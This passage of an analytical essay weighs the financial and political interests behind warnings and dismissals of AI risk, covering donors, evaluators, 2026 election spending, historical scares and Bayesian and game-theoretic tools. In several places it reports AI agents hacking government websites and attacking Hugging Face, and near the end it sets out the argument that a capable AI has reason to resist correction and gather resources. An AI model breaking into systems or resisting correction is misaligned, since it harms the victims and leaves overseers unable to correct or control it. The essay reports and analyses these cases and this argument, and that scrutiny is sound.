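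Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had changed public opinion. In it, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll shows that opinion differs between the two countries but not why. If donors had created the distrust, Americans should mostly fear what the donors fear. Yet Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi also found in their experiments that people worried more about immediate harms than about extinction. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their area, mainly because of concerns about the environment and quality of life.

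Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it believes technology has drastically improved human well-being, and that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks. Adelstein added that hundreds of groups can use similar language without coordinating, and that a risk is no less serious because some rich people believe in it. He is right on both points, but one funder this large can shape a field without giving orders, because researchers who conclude that the danger is small may find it harder to get their next grant.

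### Donors with shares in Anthropic

Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors and a non-voting observer on its board. When the company listed its shares in November 2026, his stake was expected to be worth billions, according to a New York Times article reproduced in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). He said he and Tuna had invested to promote safety, and he has publicly worried that Anthropic is moving too fast for society to control. That worry goes against his financial interest, so it is better evidence of his sincerity than his grants are.

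Donors also have personal ties to AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and once served on OpenAI's board, now works at Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, once owned a $500 million stake in Anthropic. After FTX collapsed, the stake was sold for $884 million and the proceeds went towards repaying customers, so his investment no longer gives safety groups a financial interest in Anthropic's success.

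Far more money may be coming to AI safety groups. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the listing valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion and that its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. If safety groups received 1 per cent of that, they would get more than Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. Many employees also plan to give. Coefficient Giving already seeks outside donors who can give more than $250,000 a year. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calls this a tempting offer for newly rich staff.

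A safety group that hopes for this money gains when people take the danger seriously, but it also gains when Anthropic's shares rise. It therefore has little financial reason to support a ban on advanced AI, and some reason to go easier on Anthropic than on its rivals. Nobody has shown that these incentives changed a group's position, but Sacks's account of donors simply paying to spread fear leaves out the incentive to protect the industry.

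### Are the evaluators independent?

Anthropic and OpenAI want outside evaluators to test their models. An evaluator's independence depends partly on who pays it, who chooses it, and who decides what it may see and publish. Andrew Strait, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press that there are no common standards for such tests. Conrad Stosz, who once led the US government's testing agency, said in September 2026 that the companies were not asking for more oversight from that agency, but promising to set the terms of their own audits and pick the auditors. Dario Amodei's November proposals would partly address his concern by putting government agencies or licensed outsiders in charge of the tests.

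Stosz now works for Transluce, an evaluator that has tested systems for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He wondered whether companies would give evaluators access "in a way that does not undermine their independence". Transluce would gain from more testing, but its work for OpenAI did not stop it from revealing that same month that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites.

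An evaluator can refuse fees from AI companies and still have ties to them. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that Amodei suggested could help vet Anthropic, says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Redwood's largest announced grant comes from Coefficient Giving, whose main donor owns a large stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Readers should know about this connection, but it is no reason to reject the findings, which others can check against the evidence. A government could weaken such ties by charging every large developer a fee and choosing the evaluators itself.

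### Who gains if the danger is dismissed

On 14 September 2026, President Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's on-stage interview in Los Angeles. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Trump told thousands of executives and investors over speakerphone that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax" and that "the robots will not be taking over". Huang agreed that there had been too much alarm and said companies could choose their own pace.

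Nvidia became the world's most valuable company by selling the chips that AI needs. A slowdown could reduce demand for them, and the export limits that Amodei wants would close off sales to China. Huang has at least as clear an interest in calming fears about AI as Anthropic has in urging caution. That does not make him wrong, and he has a technical understanding of AI that most commentators lack.

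Venture capital firms have a similar interest. Andreessen Horowitz has billions of dollars invested in AI start-ups and a large stake in OpenAI. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen has called a "50-state patchwork" of laws "a startup killer". Makers of open models, such as Meta, have a further reason to resist safety rules, because liability for misuse might force them to stop giving models away.

David Sacks has attracted the most scrutiny because he has helped make policy while owning AI investments. The New York Times, in *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), counted 708 technology investments in his disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. It also reported that policies he supported could bring companies such as Nvidia as much as $200 billion in new sales. Federal officials normally may not work on matters that affect their own finances,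 but the White House gave Sacks ethics waivers. Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics, called them "sham ethics waivers" in *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (The Public's Radio).

Sacks answered that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of holdings at a substantial cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. He did sell his stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But he could have lost money by entering government and still own shares that his policies make more valuable. The count of 449, however, does not show what the stakes are worth.

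David Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, also has links to lobbying. *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Utah company filing that lists two of the firm's senior executives among the three directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that opposes AI rules. Craft said that it neither funds nor takes part in the group and that its employees may serve on boards in a personal capacity. The group had promised to spend $100 million on the 2026 elections, but Hashim's publication found no sign that it did.

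Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and one of Sacks's fiercest opponents, cares less about these investments than about Sacks's policy. "It's not he's got these conflicts," Bannon told NPR. "My bigger problem is his judgment." Bannon wants AI companies to stop pursuing superintelligence until people understand the risks better.

Trump has a stake too. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that he has spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and other companies with AI projects. His larger interest may be political, since AI investment has driven much of the country's recent growth. In one post he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that, if strongly enforced, would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". This is hard to reconcile with Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, because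 rules that would ruin the leading companies could not also enrich them unless they were strict on paper and mild in practice.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, later said Trump meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. A person could agree with that and still want models tested, because a disaster can be worth preventing even if it wouldn't kill everyone or happen within ten years.

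### The money in the 2026 elections

Much of the election money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The two main networks were Leading the Future, which wants a single, light federal standard, and Public First, which wants stricter rules. The spending figures and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the information on donors comes from the Los Angeles Times and Scripps News.

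| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders ($100 million), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Anthropic ($40 million) |
| Spent on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores's race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

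Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost his primary for a seat in Congress. The other results are harder to compare, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. It also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose.

Anthropic gave money to a non-profit linked to Public First on the condition that none of it go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The condition limited how Anthropic's own money could be used, but the contribution may have freed other donors' money for campaigning. Amodei also gave $1 million himself.

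Very little of this advertising was meant to frighten or reassure anyone about AI. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) that Leading the Future planned to talk about the economy and immigration, even if that meant not mentioning AI. An advertisement for Celeste Maloy, a Republican whom Public First backed, quoted Trump's praise of her. The networks were trying to win over legislators, so their spending does not amount to a fear campaign.

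Both networks also stayed out of most close races in November. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general elections, and the observers he interviewed thought the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Two-thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good.

### China as a reason not to regulate

Before chatbots became popular, American technology companies warned that regulation would help China. The American Edge Project, founded in 2019, argued that new antitrust laws against American technology companies would strengthen their Chinese rivals. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that Facebook, now Meta, had supplied all of the $4 million the group received in its first year. Facebook was one of the companies those laws would have affected.

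In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for an order overriding state AI laws, using much the same argument, that different rules in different states could give China an edge. Trump signed an order that December. Leading the Future also promises to support a national framework for winning the race against China. In September 2026 Trump went further and dismissed talk of AI's risk to humanity as a hoax designed to help China.

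Turing warned in 1951 that machines might take control, decades before China had an AI industry, so the idea cannot have begun as a Chinese scheme. China could still have encouraged the fear later, but that claim would need evidence.

How close Chinese models are to American ones is a separate question that can be partly tested. Anyone can download an open Chinese model and compare it with American ones, whereas nobody outside the Soviet Union could count its missiles in 1958. Townhall estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which is a rough guide to the gap because many of the strongest open models are Chinese. The estimate doesn't cover what Chinese companies have not released or how many chips they can obtain.

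A small gap between American and Chinese AI would support one part of the argument, that the United States could lose its lead by slowing down alone for long. But if advanced AI might escape human control, a Chinese company four months behind would soon face the same danger, which strengthens the case for an agreement with China. A large gap would let the United States slow down with less risk of losing its lead. The size of the gap affects the choice of remedy, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real.

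Those who warn about AI use China too. Amodei cites authoritarian rivals when he argues against a complete pause, and the export limits he supports would hold back Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic. Fear of China therefore helps Anthropic here, although it helps the company's opponents in a different dispute.

### News outlets and authors

Alarm also brings attention to people who write about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reached the bestseller lists in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the institute they work for depends on donations. But Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for some twenty years by then, and he started long before the subject could sell many books. Weiss-Blatt has built a readership by attacking such warnings in a newsletter called *AI Panic*. Hashim's publication, Transformer, belongs to a journalism non-profit that has received money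 from Open Philanthropy, so it has a tie to the other side when it reports on Sacks. The Utah filing, however, is a public record.

News outlets can attract readers with frightening headlines about AI and also earn money from the AI industry, for example by selling it conference places. Fortune runs a technology conference for company chiefs. NPR disclosed at the end of its report on Sacks that it receives money from Amazon, a large investor in AI. Sacks co-hosts the podcast "All-In", which planned to charge sponsors $1 million each to attend a private reception at a White House AI event in July 2025, according to SFist (2025).

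### Do the interests cancel out?

Opposing interests are useful because each side has the money and the motive to look for the other's mistakes. Weiss-Blatt traced the donors behind safety groups, and journalists found the Craft executives in the filing. Robert Kehoe's claims about lead lasted forty years partly because no comparably rich opponent had a reason to test them.

People who want no new AI law have an advantage because they only need to block bills. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI rules need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so a minority can block them. The two sides also share some interests. NDTV Profit describes both election networks as promoters of AI that rely largely on technology money. Neither has much reason to question whether AI is as powerful as the industry believes, or to fund the case for banning superintelligence, since a ban could destroy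 much of its donors' wealth.

Averaging the claims of two interested parties gives the right answer only if they err by equal amounts in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect that they will. For mid-1961, the US Air Force's high forecast of Soviet missiles and the Army and Navy's low forecast averaged 125, but the Soviets had 4.

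## What the cases have in common and how to weigh an interested warning

Anyone who knew the American armed services' budgets in 1960 could guess which service would forecast the most Soviet missiles, but it took satellites to find out how many there were. In the other historical cases, too, people found out whether a danger was real by measuring it, and learned little about it from the motives of whoever gave the warning.

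### The cases side by side

| Case | Who spoke | What they stood to gain | Hidden backing? | Was the danger real? | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating current, 1888–90 | Edison's company and Harold Brown | Sales of direct current | Yes, until 1889 | Yes, but engineers could manage it | Physiology and long use |
| Margarine, 1886–1950 | Dairy associations and their congressmen | Protection for butter | No | Fraud was common, poisoning was not | Chemists and lists of ingredients |
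| Radio, 1938 | Newspapers | Advertising and control of news | No | Some fright, no mass panic | Surveys, letters and hospital records |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | The Air Force, a contractor and politicians | Budgets, orders and votes | Partly | The missiles were real, the Soviet lead was not | Satellite photographs |
| Polio vaccine, 2003–04 | Leaders in northern Nigeria | Political leverage and a following | No | No, apart from a rare side effect | Tests that both sides accepted |
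| Chinese COVID vaccine, 2020–21 | The US military | Influence at China's expense | Yes | No, the vaccine worked | Clinical trials |
| Leaded petrol, 1920s–80s | Its makers, who denied any danger | Sales | Partly | Yes | Lead in ice, blood and teeth |

All these speakers had something to gain, so we can't tell the true claims from the false ones by checking whether the speaker had an interest. Secrecy doesn't separate them either. Edison's company hid its help for Brown, but alternating current could kill, as he warned. The Pentagon posed as Filipinos to call a vaccine fake, but the vaccine worked. Sincerity is no better as a guide. Edison and Robert Kehoe both seem to have believed what they said, but Edison was right about the danger he described, while Kehoe was wrong to claim safety. Even a grossly exaggerated warning can be about a real danger. Brown blamed Westinghouse for 30 deaths,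 when investigators could confirm no more than two.

The speakers' treatment of outside checks seems more informative. The makers of leaded petrol asked for the right to approve government papers on its safety. Datti Ahmed's council in Nigeria rejected two committees before it accepted a test, and some Air Force officers took the failure to find missiles as a sign that they were well hidden. But Brown killed dogs in front of his critics and repeated the experiment when they objected. However, he never gave the larger animals direct current, and a single warning about a real danger can't establish a pattern.

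The campaigners' interests showed more clearly in the remedies they proposed. Live wires over the streets did need to be buried and insulated, but Brown wanted a 300-volt limit that would have crippled Westinghouse. Shopkeepers did pass margarine off as butter, but the dairymen also wanted a tax on margarine sold under its own name. The Soviet Union did have nuclear missiles, but the Air Force wanted more bombers. These campaigners started from something true and asked for what suited them, so a listener who knows a speaker's interest should examine the proposed remedy most closely.

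The table cannot show how often interested warnings are right. Of its six warnings, only the one about alternating current described a threat to life more or less correctly. The six are far from a random sample, because campaigns that went wrong are the easiest to document. General Motors' push for unleaded petrol, which was both self-interested and right, would rarely make such a list. Even if the sample were random, one correct warning in six would give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of under 1 per cent to 64 per cent.

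### Two attempts to count

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University reduced this problem by using cases that an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had identified as public controversies. Mazur's book *True Warnings and False Alarms* examines 31 of these health warnings, dating from 1948 to 1971. They covered asbestos, the birth-control pill, thalidomide and the storage of radioactive waste, among other subjects, according to RFF's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004). By the time Mazur wrote, scientists had had at least thirty years to reach agreement. He looked at who first raised each alarm, what biases its main sponsors held and how the press covered it, to see which of these a reader at the time could have used to judge whether to believe the warning.

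Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book in Resources. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more often than those from a government official or a campaigning group. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared on their own rather than during a run of other health scares. Those that sources or journalists had worked unusually hard to publicise were as likely to be valid as the rest.

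Eighteen out of 31 is 58 per cent, but with so few cases the underlying rate could lie between about 40 and 75 per cent. Lawless's list also leaves out alarms that never became controversies, both false ones that nobody took up and true ones that a manufacturer quietly dealt with. And Mazur knew how each case had turned out when he classified its beginning, which makes patterns easier to find. His clues would have failed on Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT, perhaps the most influential warning of all. She made it as a writer, not as a scientist at a research institution, and her readers had just lived through other scares, yet DDT did harm wildlife.

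Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, started from the other end, with alarms that somebody had already called false. They searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaigning groups, and arrived at 88 cases. A handful of works supplied most of them. A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected danger and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the danger did not exist. To decide, they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and then for articles in scientific journals. Their full list sorts the cases like this:

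| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy carried a risk of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| A false alarm that led to regulation | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms are under 5 per cent of the 88 cases, but this doesn't show that 95 per cent of warnings are sound, because the 88 are a collection of disputed alarms, not a sample of all alarms. The percentage also depends heavily on which cases are counted. If only the 28 real risks and the 4 false alarms count as settled, the false share is 4 out of 32, or 12.5 per cent. If the 11 alarms on which no government acted were all false as well, the share rises to 15 out of 43, or 35 per cent, which is probably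 too high, since a lack of regulation doesn't show that a danger was imaginary. Some of the 11 were certainly false, however. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and the scare led fewer British parents to have their children vaccinated, but it is not among the four because regulators never restricted the vaccine.

The 28 real risks are also open to question. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) published an earlier version of the count in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that they had labelled many highly uncertain risks "real". Cox complained, for example, that they treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper limits as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might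 sort the cases somewhat differently. Neither the list nor the verdicts came from neutral sources, since many of the works they drew on attacked regulation, and their own chapter appeared in a European series devoted mostly to warnings that governments had ignored.

Their work shows that an accusation of false alarm is often premature. They suspect that some accusations were deliberate, because companies have recruited scientists and media experts to deny risks whether or not the risks were real.

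The four false alarms show that a warning can be wrong even when nobody has a motive to mislead. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a new flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one died. As far as scientists knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had the injection, but the epidemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths. Still, it is hard to call the decision foolish given what scientists knew at the time.

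Neither study gives a starting probability for catastrophic AI risk. Most of their cases concern products and pollutants that people were already using or breathing, so doctors could eventually look for injuries. No list of past alarms can include a warning of human extinction that came true, because nobody would be left to compile it.

### How far a warning should move a listener

A *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. It tells a listener how far to move. By Bayes' rule, the odds after hearing a warning are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio:

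$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{warning if the danger is real})}{P(\text{warning if it is not})}$$

Suppose that a listener starts with a 10 per cent belief in some danger, which is odds of 1 to 9. A company that profits from fear would warn of it with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it were not. The ratio is only 1.125, and after the warning the listener's belief should be

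$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.09}{0.81} \approx 11\%$$

Suppose a toxicologist has no stake in the matter, dislikes publicity and hates to be wrong. She might warn with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not. The ratio of these probabilities is 6, and her warning should raise the same listener's belief in the danger to 0.06/0.15, or 40 per cent.

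| | Company | Toxicologist |
|---|---|---|
| Warns if the danger is real | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Warns if it is not | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.125 | 6 |
| Belief after a warning | 11% | 40% |
| Belief after silence | 5% | 5% |

The company's interest makes its warning weak evidence of danger, but not evidence of safety. The reply "they would say that" is a reason to keep an estimate of the danger near 10 per cent, not to lower it to 1. A reader who mistook the company for a neutral expert, and so raised the estimate to 40 per cent, should go back to 11 on learning of the interest. Similarly, Filipinos who learned in 2024 who had written the messages about the Chinese vaccine lost a reason to distrust it, but the evidence that it worked came from clinical trials.

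The bottom row of the table shows that silence from a company that almost always warns is about as reassuring as silence from the toxicologist, because the company has passed up a chance to profit.

The warning counts as evidence against the danger only if the ratio is below 1, meaning that the speaker would be more likely to warn if the danger were imaginary than if it were real. A company might talk freely about a fictional danger because it makes the product sound powerful, yet keep quiet about a real one for fear of a ban. If it would warn with probability 0.3 about a real danger and 0.6 about an imaginary one, its warning should cut the listener's belief from 10 per cent to about 5. Critics who treat the AI companies' warnings as evidence of safety are assuming something like this. That assumption fits poorly with the companies' announcements in 2026 that their own models had broken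 into real computer systems, since a company of this kind would have tried to hide those incidents. But the victims might have exposed the incidents anyway, so the announcements don't completely refute the assumption.

Several warnings should count for more than one only if the speakers are independent. Five independent companies whose warnings each have a likelihood ratio of 1.125 would together raise a listener's estimate from 10 per cent to about 17 per cent. If four of them are repeating the first, the estimate should stay at about 11 per cent. Newspaper readers in 1938 mistook repetition for confirmation when several papers printed the same Associated Press report.

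These probabilities are invented, and nobody can measure them exactly for a real speaker. The second, how often the speaker would warn if nothing were wrong, matters more and is easier to estimate, because a speaker's record contains past warnings that proved false. Mazur's result for hype implies that a large publicity effort has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so a listener can ignore it.

### Proof and mere assertion

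An interested speaker can still provide strong evidence by offering something the listener can check. Economists have worked out why using two kinds of model. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that speakers in the first kind can hide facts but cannot lie about them, while speakers in the second can say whatever they like.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who earns a commission and knows things about his product that the buyer doesn't. Any fact he reveals can be checked, so he can mislead only by leaving facts out. The buyer knows this and assumes that whatever the salesman leaves out is bad.

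Suppose ten sellers have products ranging in quality from 1 to 10, and buyers pay for the average quality of the products they know nothing about. That average is 5.5, so the sellers of products 6 to 10 gain by proving their quality. Buyers then know that the remaining products range from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so sellers 4 and 5 prove theirs too. The average falls to 2 and seller 3 does the same, then it falls to 1.5 and seller 2 follows. Only the worst seller stays silent, so buyers know his product is a 1. Because the buyers were suspicious and could check, they learned the quality of every product from sellers who cared only about their commissions.

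The result needs strong conditions. Revealing a fact must cost nothing, and the buyer must be able to tell when the seller is holding something back. If the seller might never have run a test, his silence could be innocent and the argument fails. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few facts out of many. The seller then presents the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those he has seen.

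A company that profits from alarm has reason to publish its most disturbing test results, so readers should assume that the unpublished ones were less disturbing. If a company profits from calm, they should assume that the unpublished results were worse, as they should have when General Motors asked the Bureau of Mines not to publish progress reports on leaded petrol. An AI company may want to alarm legislators and reassure customers at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what it has left out. Readers would not have to guess if outside evaluators could see every test.

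*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker whose claims nobody can check and whose interests differ from the listener's. In equilibrium, he cannot credibly give a precise report and says only which of a few broad ranges the truth falls in. The closer his interests are to the listener's, the more he can convey.

A simple version shows what interest does to words. Let a danger have a size $d$ between 0 and 1, with every size equally likely. An official wants a rule exactly as strict as the danger requires, so her ideal strictness is $d$. A company that knows $d$ always wants the rule stricter by an amount $b$, because the rule hurts its rivals. If she believed any number it gave her, it would report $d + b$, so she can't take its numbers at face value. But it can still tell her truthfully whether the danger is "low" or "high", provided that the line between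 them falls at the point where the company doesn't care which word she hears. That point is

$$a = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2b$$

With $b = 0.1$, the line falls at 0.3. When the official hears "low" she assumes 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and when she hears "high" she assumes 0.65. A company that knows the danger is exactly 0.3 wants a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no reason to lie. It prefers to say "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. As $b$ grows, "high" covers more cases. Once $b$ reaches a quarter, the company would call every danger high, and the official learns nothing from it.

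An executive who says he is deeply afraid, or who puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent, is offering talk that outsiders cannot check. Logs of an attack by a model count as disclosure if outsiders can inspect them. The law can make talk somewhat more like disclosure by punishing lies, as it does for what a company tells its investors.

### AI risk without the companies' word

A strict reader can disregard everything that interested parties merely assert about catastrophic AI risk, but the rule has to apply to both sides. It excludes what Dario Amodei and Sam Altman assert about how dangerous AI is, and what Jensen Huang, David Sacks and Meta assert about how exaggerated the danger is. By the earlier arithmetic, the reader loses little by disregarding either side's assertions.

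Incidents that outsiders can examine still count under this rule. The attack on Hugging Face had a victim outside OpenAI, and outside researchers helped investigate it. The evaluator Transluce revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked government websites. These cases show that some recent models have entered computer systems without permission, but not that a later model could do so on a scale that would kill people or make the model impossible to recall.

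Tests by government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute don't depend on a company's description of its own model, though the testers still need access to the model. Such a test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, or that it tries to when it has the chance, but not how often this would happen outside the laboratory or how well people would respond. Testers also lack common standards, as Andrew Strait has pointed out, so a model that passes one laboratory's test might fail another's.

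#### Surveys of researchers

Since no test yields a probability of catastrophe, people have asked experts for one. The largest survey, in 2023, drew responses from 2,778 AI researchers. One version of the question asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent among the 1,321 who answered that version. A minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

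Survey answers are better evidence than an executive's speech because answering a survey doesn't win customers or block rivals, but they are still only opinions. Knowing how to build AI doesn't make a person good at forecasting its effects on civilisation, and the result depends on who answers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to an adapted version of the question was 50.5 per cent before the event began. Most of the difference from the researchers' answers probably comes from the kind of person who attends such an event. Funding from donors who worry about AI could also bias a survey, although others can repeat the questions.

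#### Forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel that includes AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In May and June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers under two assumptions about progress. In the slow case, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid case it can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

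| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Someone who thought the two cases equally likely and ignored everything in between would estimate roughly 6 per cent by 2100. That is close to the researchers' median, but the two figures are estimates for different events. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity could leave survivors in control, and AI could take control permanently without killing anyone.

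The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public. If a fear campaign had frightened ordinary people, one would expect them to be more worried than the specialists, but on this question they were much less worried.

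*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's predictions fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. That gap does not by itself show that the leaders are exaggerating, because forecasters have a record of underestimating AI progress. In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. Experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

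The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions that already had answers was almost unrelated to how much danger they saw by 2100. The underestimates are therefore evidence against forecasts that AI's abilities will grow slowly, but they don't show that the most worried forecasters are right about what AI will do to people.

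#### People who left

Some of those who warn have given up a job to do it. Swoboda and colleagues recount that Geoffrey Hinton announced in May 2023 that he was leaving Google, mainly so he could criticise it freely. His work on neural networks underlies modern AI, and he later won a Nobel Prize. Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon likewise left leading AI companies.

A resignation is good evidence of sincerity, because an employee who only wanted to raise the value of his shares would do better to stay. It is weaker evidence of danger. In an industry with 10,000 technical staff, if the danger were trivial but one person in a thousand became wrongly convinced that it was serious, ten people would be ready to resign in alarm, and newspapers would interview all of them. Hinton, who was 75 and already famous, also gave up less by leaving than a young engineer would. Former staff can add knowledge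 of particular events inside the companies, and those claims are stronger evidence when someone else can confirm them.

#### Experts who disagree

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects well-known figures' estimates of the chance of doom from AI, which range from below 0.01 per cent, from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, to 99.9 per cent, from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Several people on the list work for AI companies or lead groups that campaign about the danger. Hinton, at 10 to 20 per cent, and the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, at 20, have less to gain. An average of the estimates would be worthless, because some of the people listed are famous partly for their views on the subject and they don't all mean the same thing by doom.

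Some of the doubters have no AI to sell either. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute calls the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She doubts that a superintelligent system would not care about human values. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, questions the credibility of people who praised AI's potential and then switched to warning about it. This is a fair objection to their testimony, but it is not evidence against the danger.

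*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey by two opponents of the sceptics, includes older objections. The computer scientist Michael Littman argued in 2015 that designing safeguards for general AI was like designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer, thought people worried about AI were confusing progress in one part of the field with the far harder task of building a mind with a will of its own. Objections that rest on AI being distant or impossible to study have lost much of their force, since researchers can now watch AI agents misbehave. Mitchell's objection has not, because it concerns the goals a very capable system would have rather than when it will arrive.

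Anyone can examine the reply to Mitchell without trusting the person who makes it. Swoboda and colleagues set out the steps of the argument. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do. Whatever goal the machine ends up with, staying switched on and gathering resources will usually help it reach that goal, so it has a reason to resist correction. If it is also much more capable than people, they may be unable to correct it. On this view, a system could fully understand human values and still not act on them. Mitchell thinks a system that intelligent would not be indifferent to human values, and no experiment on a weaker model can fully settle which view is right.

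Another objection is that catastrophe requires many things to go wrong in succession, and that people could prevent it by stopping any one of them. If there are five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is 3 per cent. So two honest people with no money at stake can reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten because they disagree moderately about each step. The calculation also covers only one route to catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues describe a second, in which people use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. A person who thinks that machines will never want anything could still fear that one.
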